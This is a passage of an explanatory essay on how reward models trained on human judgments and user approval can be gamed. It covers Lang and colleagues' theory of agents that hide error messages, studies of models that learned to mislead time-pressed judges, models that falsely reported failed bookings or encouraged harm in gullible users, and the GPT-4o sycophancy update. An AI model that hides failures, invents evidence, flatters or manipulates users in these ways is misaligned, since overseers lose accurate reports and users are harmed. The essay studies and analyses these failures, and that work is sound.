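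Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users of social media and a detection website had flagged as possible fakes during 2024. They compared published detectors' scores on this material with their scores on the academic test sets. They also retrained each detector on 60% of the new collection and tested it on the rest. For each medium, the table gives the AUC of the detector that did best after retraining and that of the best commercial product.

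| Medium | Academic test sets | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Same, after retraining | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Voice | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Image | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

No commercial detector reached 90% accuracy, the figure Chandra and colleagues took as a cautious estimate for trained human analysts. The collection is probably harder to judge than everyday material, because people submitted what they couldn't judge for themselves. The voice results may overstate the commercial detectors' accuracy, since some of the labels were based partly on the output of commercial detectors.

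Part of the gap came from poor tuning. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) adjusted the training settings of one of the simple image detectors more carefully. Its accuracy on the same images rose by 18 percentage points to 81%, against 82% for the best commercial product. But the gap also appears in other collections. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested detectors on political deepfakes from social media and concluded that those from universities and governments were not ready for direct use. *AUDDT* (2025) found that a voice detector that could identify some unfamiliar fakes in studio-quality speech fell almost to chance on real-world recordings.

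Voice detectors make more errors on speech from newer generators. Sharma and Wang (2026), in *VoxENES 2026*, tested eight detectors on English and Spanish speech from ten recent synthesis systems. They reported the equal error rate, which is a detector's error rate when it is set to miss fakes as often as it flags real speech as fake. Guessing gives 50%. The best detector's rate was 29%, and half of the eight scored 47% or more. Routine changes to a recording, such as those caused by transmission, moved the best detector's rate between 17% and 48%. That detector had apparently learned incidental traces of particular synthesis systems. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about detectors that were nearly perfect on familiar synthesisers but about 30 times worse on eight unfamiliar ones, in a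 small test of 326 recordings.

Faked happy voices may be especially likely to fool a reward model, but this has had little testing. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out that most research on voice fakes has used neutral speech read from a text and has paid little attention to emotional expression. A designer who needs to detect synthetic laughter would therefore have few results to rely on.

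Even a perfect deepfake detector would catch only some of the household cases. It should pass both last Christmas's footage and video of an unhappy person smiling, because both are genuine video of real people.

### What retraining achieves

Designers can retrain a reward model on the fakes they discover. Leike and colleagues intended something like this from the start, with the user giving feedback while the agent trains, so that the reward model keeps up with new behaviour.

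Retraining a judge on examples of fake answers works well against known tricks. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentences of 20,000 worked solutions, labelled them as wrong answers and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. None of the test phrases was among them. The retrained judges accepted almost no empty answers, although the larger one still accepted about 5% of some kinds on one set of questions. The smaller one still marked ordinary answers well, and its agreement with human markers, corrected for chance, was 0.90, where 1 is perfect. Training on opening sentences also made the judges better at rejecting bare punctuation, which the added examples didn't contain.

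Deepfake detectors also benefit from constant updating. BitMind, which sells one, runs a competition in which some participants generate fakes and others try to detect them, and uses the results to build new versions of its detector. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) evaluated the company's detector on generators that were new to the first version. Between the earliest and latest versions, the AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video.

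A detector with an AUC of that size can still miss most fakes. On the videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024, the detector had an AUC of 0.82, better than any commercial product Chandra and colleagues had tested. But when Miyachi and Uys set it to flag only 1% of real videos, it caught 24% of the fakes. Suppose the household robot submits 10,000 clips, 100 of them fake. At that setting, the detector would flag 24 fakes and 99 genuine clips. The other 76 fakes would be rewarded, and training would reinforce whatever they had in common.

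Blocking one trick can also lead the policy to exploit another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with a rule that rejected one trick. In three of the four, the first trick the policy exploited was the one they had predicted would replace the blocked one.

Gao and colleagues estimated what regular retraining could gain. If designers split a reinforcement-learning run of total distance d into k equal rounds, and train a new reward model on fresh feedback for each, the final true score rises by

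β d log k.

With β = 0.2 and d = 5, going from one round to two adds about 0.7, and going from two to four adds about the same again. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and Gao and colleagues expected it to fail when the rounds become very short. Retraining also doesn't reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from ordinary random error.

In the million-plan example, retraining on one discovered fake leaves nine others, and the top-scoring plan is still a fake. If each correction removed only the fake that prompted it, the designer would need ten rounds. Corrections that generalise, like those of Zhao and colleagues, would reduce that number, but more rounds would be needed if the robot learned new skills in the meantime. In every round, someone must also recognise that the winning plan was a fake. Lyu and colleagues used a program that had the correct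 answer to every problem, but in a household, people watching the clips have to spot the fakes.

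## What happens when human judges see only part of what happened?

A reward model learns from human judges' answers, including their mistakes. Collecting more answers doesn't correct a mistake that all the judges make.

A simulated robot hand exploited such a mistake in 2017. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were training agents by the method that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. For each pair they picked the better clip, called the two equal, or said they couldn't compare them. An answer took three to five seconds on average. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices by assuming that

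P(clip 1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards the model assigns to the two clips. If the totals are 2 and 1, for example, the first clip should win 73% of the time. The agent trained on the model's rewards while contractors compared clips of its latest behaviour.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved the problem without changing the learning method, by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the human evaluators judge depth.

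The method allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a contractor answered at random. That assumption doesn't cover an optical illusion, which pushes every judge toward the same wrong answer. OpenAI's post describes only this case and doesn't estimate how often such cases occur.

### From the judge's belief to the reward

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out a general theory of partial observability in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods to which the robot hand's training belongs. In their model the agent sees everything and the judge doesn't. It has these parts:

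- a state sequence s, which is everything that happened during one attempt at the task;
- the true return G(s), the total reward that the judge would give after seeing everything;
- the observation O(s), which is all the judge actually sees;
- the belief B(s | o), the probability that the judge assigns to sequence s after observing o.

A judge who observes o can't look up G(s), and so averages over the sequences that might lie behind the observation:

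believed return of o = Σ B(s | o) G(s).

Given two observations, the judge is more likely to prefer the one with the higher believed return, under the same kind of rule that Christiano and colleagues used. But the standard algorithm assumes that the judge saw the whole state sequence, so it learns a return function, G_obs, that gives each sequence the believed return of what the judge saw. The designer wants a policy with a high average true return, J, but training produces one with a high average return under G_obs, written J_obs.

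The judge in this model has the right values and an explicit belief about everything they cannot see. Lang and colleagues called their assumptions about human choice optimistic and expected real judges to do at least as badly.

### Hiding an error message

The main example is an agent that installs software while a judge reads the log. The agent first installs graphics drivers, worth 1 point. It can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add a short instruction to its command to discard any error message. The judge dislikes concealment, so a hidden failure scores r points lower than a visible one.

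In one of the paper's settings, r is 1 and the installation succeeds half the time. If the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, the judge thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure and that it never tried. The outcomes then score as follows.

| What happened after the drivers | What the log contains about CUDA | True return | Believed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Success message | 11 | 11 |
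| Installation failed, error visible | Error message | −4 | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | Nothing | −5 | −2 |
| Agent stopped | Nothing | 1 | −2 |

The believed return of −2 is the average of −5 and 1, the two possible returns when the log is silent. A visible error therefore lowers the believed return more than a hidden one, although a judge who saw both would consider the hidden error worse. An agent that logs its errors averages 3.5 in both believed and actual return. An agent that hides them averages 4.5 in believed return but only 3 in actual return, so training favours hiding errors.

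A more suspicious judge can prevent this. Hiding stops paying once the judge's probability of a hidden failure exceeds

5 / (5 + r),

which is about 83% when r is 1. It falls to 50% when r is 5, because a judge who hates concealment marks silent logs down harder. Lang and colleagues also trained agents on the choices of a simulated judge, and the agents switched from hiding to honest logging exactly where the formula predicted.

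But suspicion can cause a different failure. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the best plan is to install the drivers and stop, for a return of 1. A judge who is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure values that log at −4.4. Attempting to install CUDA with errors left visible averages −2.5, which looks better. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that nearly always fails, because the error message shows that it didn't hide the failure. In this setting, no level of suspicion makes standard training choose the best plan, because attempting the installation with errors hidden always looks better than stopping. It produces the same silent log when it fails and a success message when it works.

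### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues named and precisely defined these two failures. The overestimation error E⁺ of a state sequence is the amount by which its believed return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which the believed return falls below the true return, or zero if it doesn't. Each policy has an average of both errors over the state sequences it produces.

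A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher. The agent that hides errors meets this definition when the reference policy is honest logging. The definition does not require that the agent intend anyone to believe something false.

*Overjustification* occurs when a policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy and also a lower J. The judge underestimates the agent less, but the agent is doing worse. Lang and colleagues compared this to a doctoral student who meets with an adviser for an hour a week. The student could describe last week's work in fifteen minutes but spends the whole hour on it, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

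A robot in the household would be deceptively inflating its score if it shut the door on a crying resident before the camera could record the crying. It would be overjustifying if it woke a contented resident from a nap so that the camera could record a smile.

In another of their examples, an agent installs Python and then, optionally, NumPy, a library for numerical work. The default log mentions NumPy only if its installation fails, so no errors are hidden, but a log that doesn't mention NumPy can mean either success or no attempt. Success earns 5 points, failure loses 1, and each has a 50% chance. The agent can also switch on detailed logging, which proves a success but loses 1 point because it annoys the judge. The best policy is to install NumPy with the default log, which adds 2 points on average.

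If a judge believes with probability 0.9 that a silent log means success, the log earns 4.5 points, and the agent learns to skip the installation. If that probability is only 0.1, a silent log earns 0.5 points, and the agent learns to switch on detailed logging, which really adds 1.5. The agent's behavior changes at a probability of 0.3. The quiet installation never earns the highest score, whatever the probability.

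The definitions are slightly awkward because the agent that skips NumPy counts as overjustifying as well as inflating, even though it has justified nothing. Its underestimation error falls only because it no longer has any successes that the judge could miss.

### Why one of the two must occur

The central theorem compares a policy that is best by J but not by J_obs with one that is best by J_obs but not by J. If observations are deterministic (each state always produces the same observation), the second policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the first.

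The reason is short. For every state sequence, the believed return equals the true return plus the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. Averaged over a policy, this gives

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Moving from the truly best policy to the one that training selects raises J_obs and lowers J. E⁺ − E⁻ must therefore rise, so either E⁺ goes up or E⁻ goes down. A rise in E⁺ together with a higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and a fall in E⁻ together with a lower J is called overjustification. In the CUDA example, honest logging scores 3.5 on both measures, while hiding raises J_obs to 4.5 and lowers J to 3, a gap of 1.5 that is entirely due to overestimation.

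The theorem applies to policies that are optimal after unlimited feedback, and it gives no estimate of how large the errors will be. It also covers methods that train the policy directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. It doesn't cover agents that report on their own work, because observations in the model depend only on the state of the environment.

It also depends on the judge not knowing the agent's policy. If a perfect reasoner knew exactly how the agent behaves and how the environment works, their errors would average out to zero, and J_obs would equal J. For example, a judge who learned that the agent always discards error messages would take a silent log as proof of failure. Real judges sometimes learn an agent's habits, but training keeps changing those habits.

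### Correcting for what the judge can't see

The standard algorithm goes wrong partly because it assumes the judge saw everything. Lang and colleagues asked how much an algorithm could recover if it were given the judge's exact beliefs.

In the NumPy example, the algorithm can recover the value of every outcome. Logs with only one explanation determine the value of stopping after Python and of every other outcome except a quiet success. The silent log earns 4.5 points more than Python alone. If the algorithm knows that the judge gave success a probability of 0.9, it can divide 4.5 by 0.9 to get the correct value of 5. An agent trained on that value installs NumPy quietly.

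The CUDA example is harder. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors, and the judge values both cases at 10. From the feedback, the algorithm can learn only an average of the two values, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each case is. If the judge thinks them equally likely, values of 0 for a success without error suppression and 20 for a success with it would produce the same feedback. An algorithm that happened to settle on these values would train the agent to suppress errors, even though its model of the judge was perfect.

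In general, two return functions give the same feedback when, apart from a constant, their difference meets two conditions. It must average to zero under the judge's belief for every possible observation, and it must be possible to produce it by changing the rewards of individual states. Lang and colleagues wrote this set of differences as

ker B ∩ im Γ,

where B converts true returns into believed ones and Γ adds up the rewards of individual states. They called the set the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, feedback determines the return function up to a constant. If it contains more, feedback alone can't pick out the right one, and some of the candidates lead to policies even worse than those of the standard method.

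Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four settings of the two examples, again with a simulated judge. The standard method chose a suboptimal policy in all four settings, while the corrected method found the best policy in three of them. In the CUDA setting, the corrected method's policy still had a 50% chance of hiding errors. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, because ambiguity remained in that setting too.

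In practice, an algorithm would have only an estimate of the judge's belief. Lang and colleagues proved that when there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in that estimate causes at most a proportional error in the learned returns. How small the first error must be depends on the example, and the guarantee doesn't cover large errors. In the NumPy case, if the judge's probability is 0.9 and the algorithm uses 0.8, it values a quiet success at about 5.6 instead of 5 and still picks the right policy. If the judge's probability is 0.1 and the algorithm uses 0.9, it values a quiet success at about 0.56, and the agent goes back to detailed logging.

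Nobody could write down such a belief for a real household, because people don't have probabilities for every possible history of a home, and different judges have different expectations. Lang and colleagues thought it more realistic to model what judges expect about the features that matter to them. They also suggested combining judgments based on partial views, which take less effort to collect, with judgments based on the full record.

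A simplified calculation gives an idea of how much checking this might take. In the CUDA setting with even odds, suppose the judge investigates a fraction f of the hidden failures and gives each its true score of −5, while the rest still score −2. If the agent's reward is the average, hiding earns less than the −4 for a visible error only when f is above two thirds. Harsher penalties for concealment would lower that threshold.

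### An experiment with human judges

Lang and colleagues tested only simulated judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two kinds of task to measure how real people's judgments changed after a model had such training.

In the first, a language model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The judges were 35 native English speakers hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could read the passage but had only three minutes to decide whether the answer was correct. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write tests and run the program. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

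The reward during training came from stand-ins for human approval, not from these judges. For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models. One was trained on people's evaluations of answers and arguments in this type of task, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset, because students in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward's correlation with the students' ratings was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation among the students themselves.

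The judges then evaluated answers to 250 questions or problems for each task. Some answers came from before training and some from after, and the judges didn't know which were which. The table shows the results as percentages. A false positive is a wrong answer that a judge accepted, and the false positive rate covers only cases where the model was wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
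|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The models' true accuracy barely improved. With the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points, according to the figures that *The Policy Cliff* (2025) quotes from the study. The judges had only two options, so their error rate of 58.5% was worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

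Carelessness doesn't explain the change. The students spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training (558 seconds, compared with 540 before) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the judges, depending on the setting. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less.

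The judges' comments help explain what changed. Before training, the models already invented evidence, but some of it was irrelevant to the answer. After training, they invented convincing statistics and kept their arguments consistent. Their programs became harder to read, so the judges relied more on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. One faulty program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset.

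Lang and colleagues would call the false positives overestimation errors. The cause is somewhat different here, because the judges had the passage but lacked the time to use it. Still, someone who can check only a few paragraphs of a long passage has to guess about the rest.

### The missing story

Researchers often cited this study as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the study's code and argued that its method differed greatly from ordinary training.

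The code cut each passage to 482 tokens before giving it to the model in training. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it answered no in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, each run settled on one letter, which the model ended up giving as its answer about 98% of the time.

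They then repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed close to 50%. When they kept the newer model but went back to the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance, so the full passage accounted for most of the improvement. This didn't meet their definition of reward hacking, which requires accuracy to fall while the reward rises. That definition is narrow, since a policy that gains reward without gaining accuracy has also learned something other than the task.

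Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study, so it's still unknown whether the judges' error rates would replicate. In the programming task, the original study's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues thought this might explain part of the effect there but would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of it. Wen's team told them the limited information was deliberate, because real judges don't have time to read everything. The original paper doesn't mention either restriction.

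The critique greatly weakens the claim that standard training misleads judges by default, but it fits the theory of Lang and colleagues well. A reward model without the passage can't distinguish a true argument from an equally polished false one, so it scores them the same. The model being trained was also missing most of the passage, so it could rarely get reward by answering correctly. When the researchers restored the passage, the model could give honest answers and the reward model could recognise them. This worked because the missing information existed and the researchers could supply it.

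Newer work is consistent with the original study but doesn't replicate it. *The Policy Cliff* interprets the result as a sudden jump from one style of answering to another under a flawed reward, but it relies on the same data. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a separate experiment, in which RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a set of tests called Marketplace, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifications, unverified claims and "paltering", which means using true statements to create a false impression. These measures concern the model's language, so they don't show how many people came to believe something false. Chandna and colleagues themselves accepted that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and said that this had already happened in commercial systems trained on ordinary users' feedback.

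### Can an AI assistant help the judge?

Researchers have tried having language models help human judges by splitting a task into smaller pieces, writing test cases, criticising an answer, or debating another model in front of the judge. Wen and colleagues reviewed this work and found that only one of the studies they cited, on written critiques, had measured performance on subtle, misleading errors. Results on ordinary mistakes may not apply to these errors, because training against a judge removes the mistakes that the judge easily notices. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, for instance, the trained model made fewer of the obvious mistakes that the students looked for first.

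Writing tests looks like a promising way to check programs. The faulty program that passed 26.8% of the dataset's tests would have had only about a 2% chance of passing three of them chosen at random. It passed the student's tests because those were simpler. An assistant would therefore help most by writing tests that differ from the ones people usually write. But an agent trained against the assistant for long enough might learn to pass those too.

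Automatic detectors have done worse. Wen and colleagues tried an improved version of an earlier probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. The earlier probe had an AUC of 0.993 at spotting faulty programs from a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code when a trigger appeared. The improved version did little better than guessing on programs from Wen and colleagues' own training. A detector's success against deliberately planted deception is therefore weak evidence that it will catch deception that training produces unprompted.

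How much an assistant can help also depends on why the judge makes mistakes. If the evidence is available but too long to read, as with the 5,000-token passages, an assistant can point to the paragraph that contradicts an answer, and the judge can check it in seconds. If the evidence never reached the judge, the assistant must get it from somewhere else. An assistant that reads the same silent log can only guess about CUDA, unless it can check the computer itself, as the judge in *VeriCUA* did. In the household, an assistant could search a year of footage for the evenings when a resident sat alone, but it couldn't find out what happened behind a door the robot had closed.

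## Do systems trained on user approval make users better off?

Many chatbots invite people to rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users know what they wanted and how the answer made them feel, while a paid judge can only guess. Companies also have practical reasons to train on these ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives three: the ratings cost nothing, satisfied users use the product more, and a system can use the ratings to adapt to each person.

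But a thumbs-up can follow very different events, as these invented cases show.

| What the assistant does | How the user feels | What happens to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a flight booking that failed | Relieved | Has no seat |
| Tells a gambler that a big win is close | Encouraged | Loses more money |
| Helps a smoker plan how to quit | Encouraged | Smokes less |

Only the false booking is faked evidence in the strict sense, because the assistant makes the task look finished without finishing it. The gambler really does feel encouraged and his rating reports this accurately, so even a perfect lie detector wouldn't stop the rating from misleading a reward model that learns from ratings. In r = R(O(s)), the observation O(s) now consists of the conversation and the user's approval, and all three users approve.

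A designer could catch the false booking by giving the reward model the airline's records. The gambler's conversation may already contain enough for a sensible reader to recognise the advice as bad, but his thumbs-up labels it as good. Showing the reward model more of the conversation would not correct that label, so the designer would need to get different ones.

### Training on simulated users

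Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a language model trains on such ratings. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training, and built four settings:

- In *therapy-talk*, a user describes a problem such as gambling, smoking or anger.
- In *booking-assistance*, the model tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event for the user, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.
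- In *action-advice*, a user who is unsure about trying something harmful asks for advice and then decides what to do.
- In *political-questions*, a user asks about a political topic in a way that reveals their own opinion.

Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as having a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as having a thumbs-down. They adjusted the model to make replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely, then collected new conversations.

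When all the simulated users were willing to reward harmful replies, the model learned to give them within a few rounds. In the booking setting, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, tried to talk users out of the trip, or asked for more details as if it had never tried to book. In therapy-talk, it encouraged violence, theft and drug use. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets, was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to buy more tickets. The trained model praised the plan and suggested how to hide it.

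These results include both kinds of failure. The false booking reports are faked evidence. The pharmacist's case is the other kind, because she got the encouragement she wanted. In some action-advice replies, which fall in between, the model left out the risks of a choice the user then enjoyed.

Harmful behaviour also increased when Williams and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. But no real person rated the replies. The booking tool failed consistently, and the harmful choices in action-advice led to good experiences, which the researchers acknowledged was unrealistic. They wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, and did not estimate how often it does.

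### Finding the users who reward bad advice

Most people who ask for help with their drinking would probably not reward an assistant for telling them to drink more. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their therapy-talk experiment with a mixture of users. They called users "gameable" if the model could win their approval by harmful means. The model saw a short description of each user, with gameable users described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

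Some invented ratings show why this pays. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 5, while other users rate them 2 and 7. With 2% gameable users, the average ratings are

honest advice for everyone: 6.96
encouragement for everyone: 2.14
encouragement only for gameable users: 7.04.

Targeting has the highest average rating, but only by 0.08 points over honest advice, so a designer watching the average would hardly notice the change. With these ratings, encouragement earns a higher expected rating than honest advice whenever the model's probability that a user is gameable exceeds 5/9, or about 56%. Since only 2% of users are gameable, reaching that probability requires a clue at least 61 times as common among them as among other users. A description of someone as extremely trusting of the chatbot could easily be that informative.

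The model could also target gameable users without the word "gullible". In further tests, half the users were gameable. In one test, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned this rule faster than the original one. In another, both groups started with identical messages and descriptions, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

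Paid judges are somewhat safer from such targeting, because the model usually has no information about the individual judge and can exploit only weaknesses that many judges share. A chatbot that remembers its users has much more information about each person, as does the household robot, which could learn which resident laughs most after a drink.

### Safeguards that partly worked

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful advice in therapy-talk, even when the safety data made up as much as 75% of the total, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which made the remaining problem harder to see. Even without the safety data, tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) had often shown little change. When only 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not differ from the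 original model's.

They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried four filters, which were a general question about harm, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. The filters often reduced the harm, but none was best in every setting. In therapy-talk and political-questions they removed most obvious cases, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to steer people away from booking instead. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar substitution when they blocked one trick against an AI judge.

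The models' written reasoning gave little warning either. When Williams and colleagues gave a trained model a hidden space to reason in before replying, it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and sometimes justified manipulating the user in the same way. They noted that this reasoning may not reflect how the model chose its replies. Still, a reviewer looking for openly selfish plans would rarely have found one.

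### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

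OpenAI had trained the model on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes involving memory and more recent information. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

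OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Its automated tests of behaviour gave good results, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied on ratings, preferences between answers and usage patterns, so it measured much the same approval that the new signal rewarded. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

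Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the episode, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

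The episode shows that flattery can pass a large company's checks, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the flattery, because OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal. OpenAI also wrote in its first post that it already used such ratings to shape its models, but in the later post it described them as an additional reward in this update. It may have used them differently before. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky because he didn't think anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

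### Flattery and quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how much people like flattery and whether it harms them, in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two experiments, participants imagined being someone whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either supported or criticised that person's actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised what they had done. The table gives the effect of the supportive replies, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

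| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply | Willingness to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like style (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI (801) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live conversation (800) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

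A reward based on either approval measure would favour the supportive replies in all three experiments. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support. Neither the style of the reply nor the belief that a human had written it made a significant difference to how people judged the dispute.

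Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 AI models on requests for advice and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When forum members agreed that someone was in the wrong, the models still took that person's side in 51% of cases.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so some of the effect may come from the criticism in the other group. Willingness to apologise is also a doubtful measure of welfare, since a person who did nothing wrong may be better off not apologising. This matters most for the live conversations, which were deliberately about ambiguous conflicts, according to the 2025 preprint of the same paper, so some participants may have been right to become more confident.

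### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. In the main trial, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose situations in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that uncritical support could do harm.

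People with the flattering version felt more understood by it, found it more helpful and felt better after each conversation than people with the neutral version. But they ended up less satisfied with their contact with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70. This is a small effect, with a Cohen's d (the difference divided by the standard deviation) of 0.20. The gap between their inclination to ask friends and family for advice and to ask the chatbot was also 0.37 points smaller (d = 0.19).

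Several other measures showed no significant difference between the flattering and neutral versions:

- time spent with other people (d = −0.03)
- feeling understood by other people (d = −0.08)
- intellectual humility (d = 0.01)
- a tendency to rate oneself above the average person (d = 0.06).

Users' emotional well-being did not differ among the three chatbots either. The trial found a clear gain in approval, one small negative social effect and no sign of a lasting benefit. The comparisons with the neutral version don't show whether people would have been better off with no chatbot, and three weeks may be too short for larger effects to appear.

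In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three versions without knowing which was which. When they chose one to continue with, 54.6% picked the flattering version, well above the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were more likely than the others to say their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that letting users choose a chatbot's style probably wouldn't be enough to prevent the problem.

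### Time spent and loneliness

A company might reward a chatbot for the time people spend with it instead of for their ratings. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what correlates with that time. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, though participants didn't always do so. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

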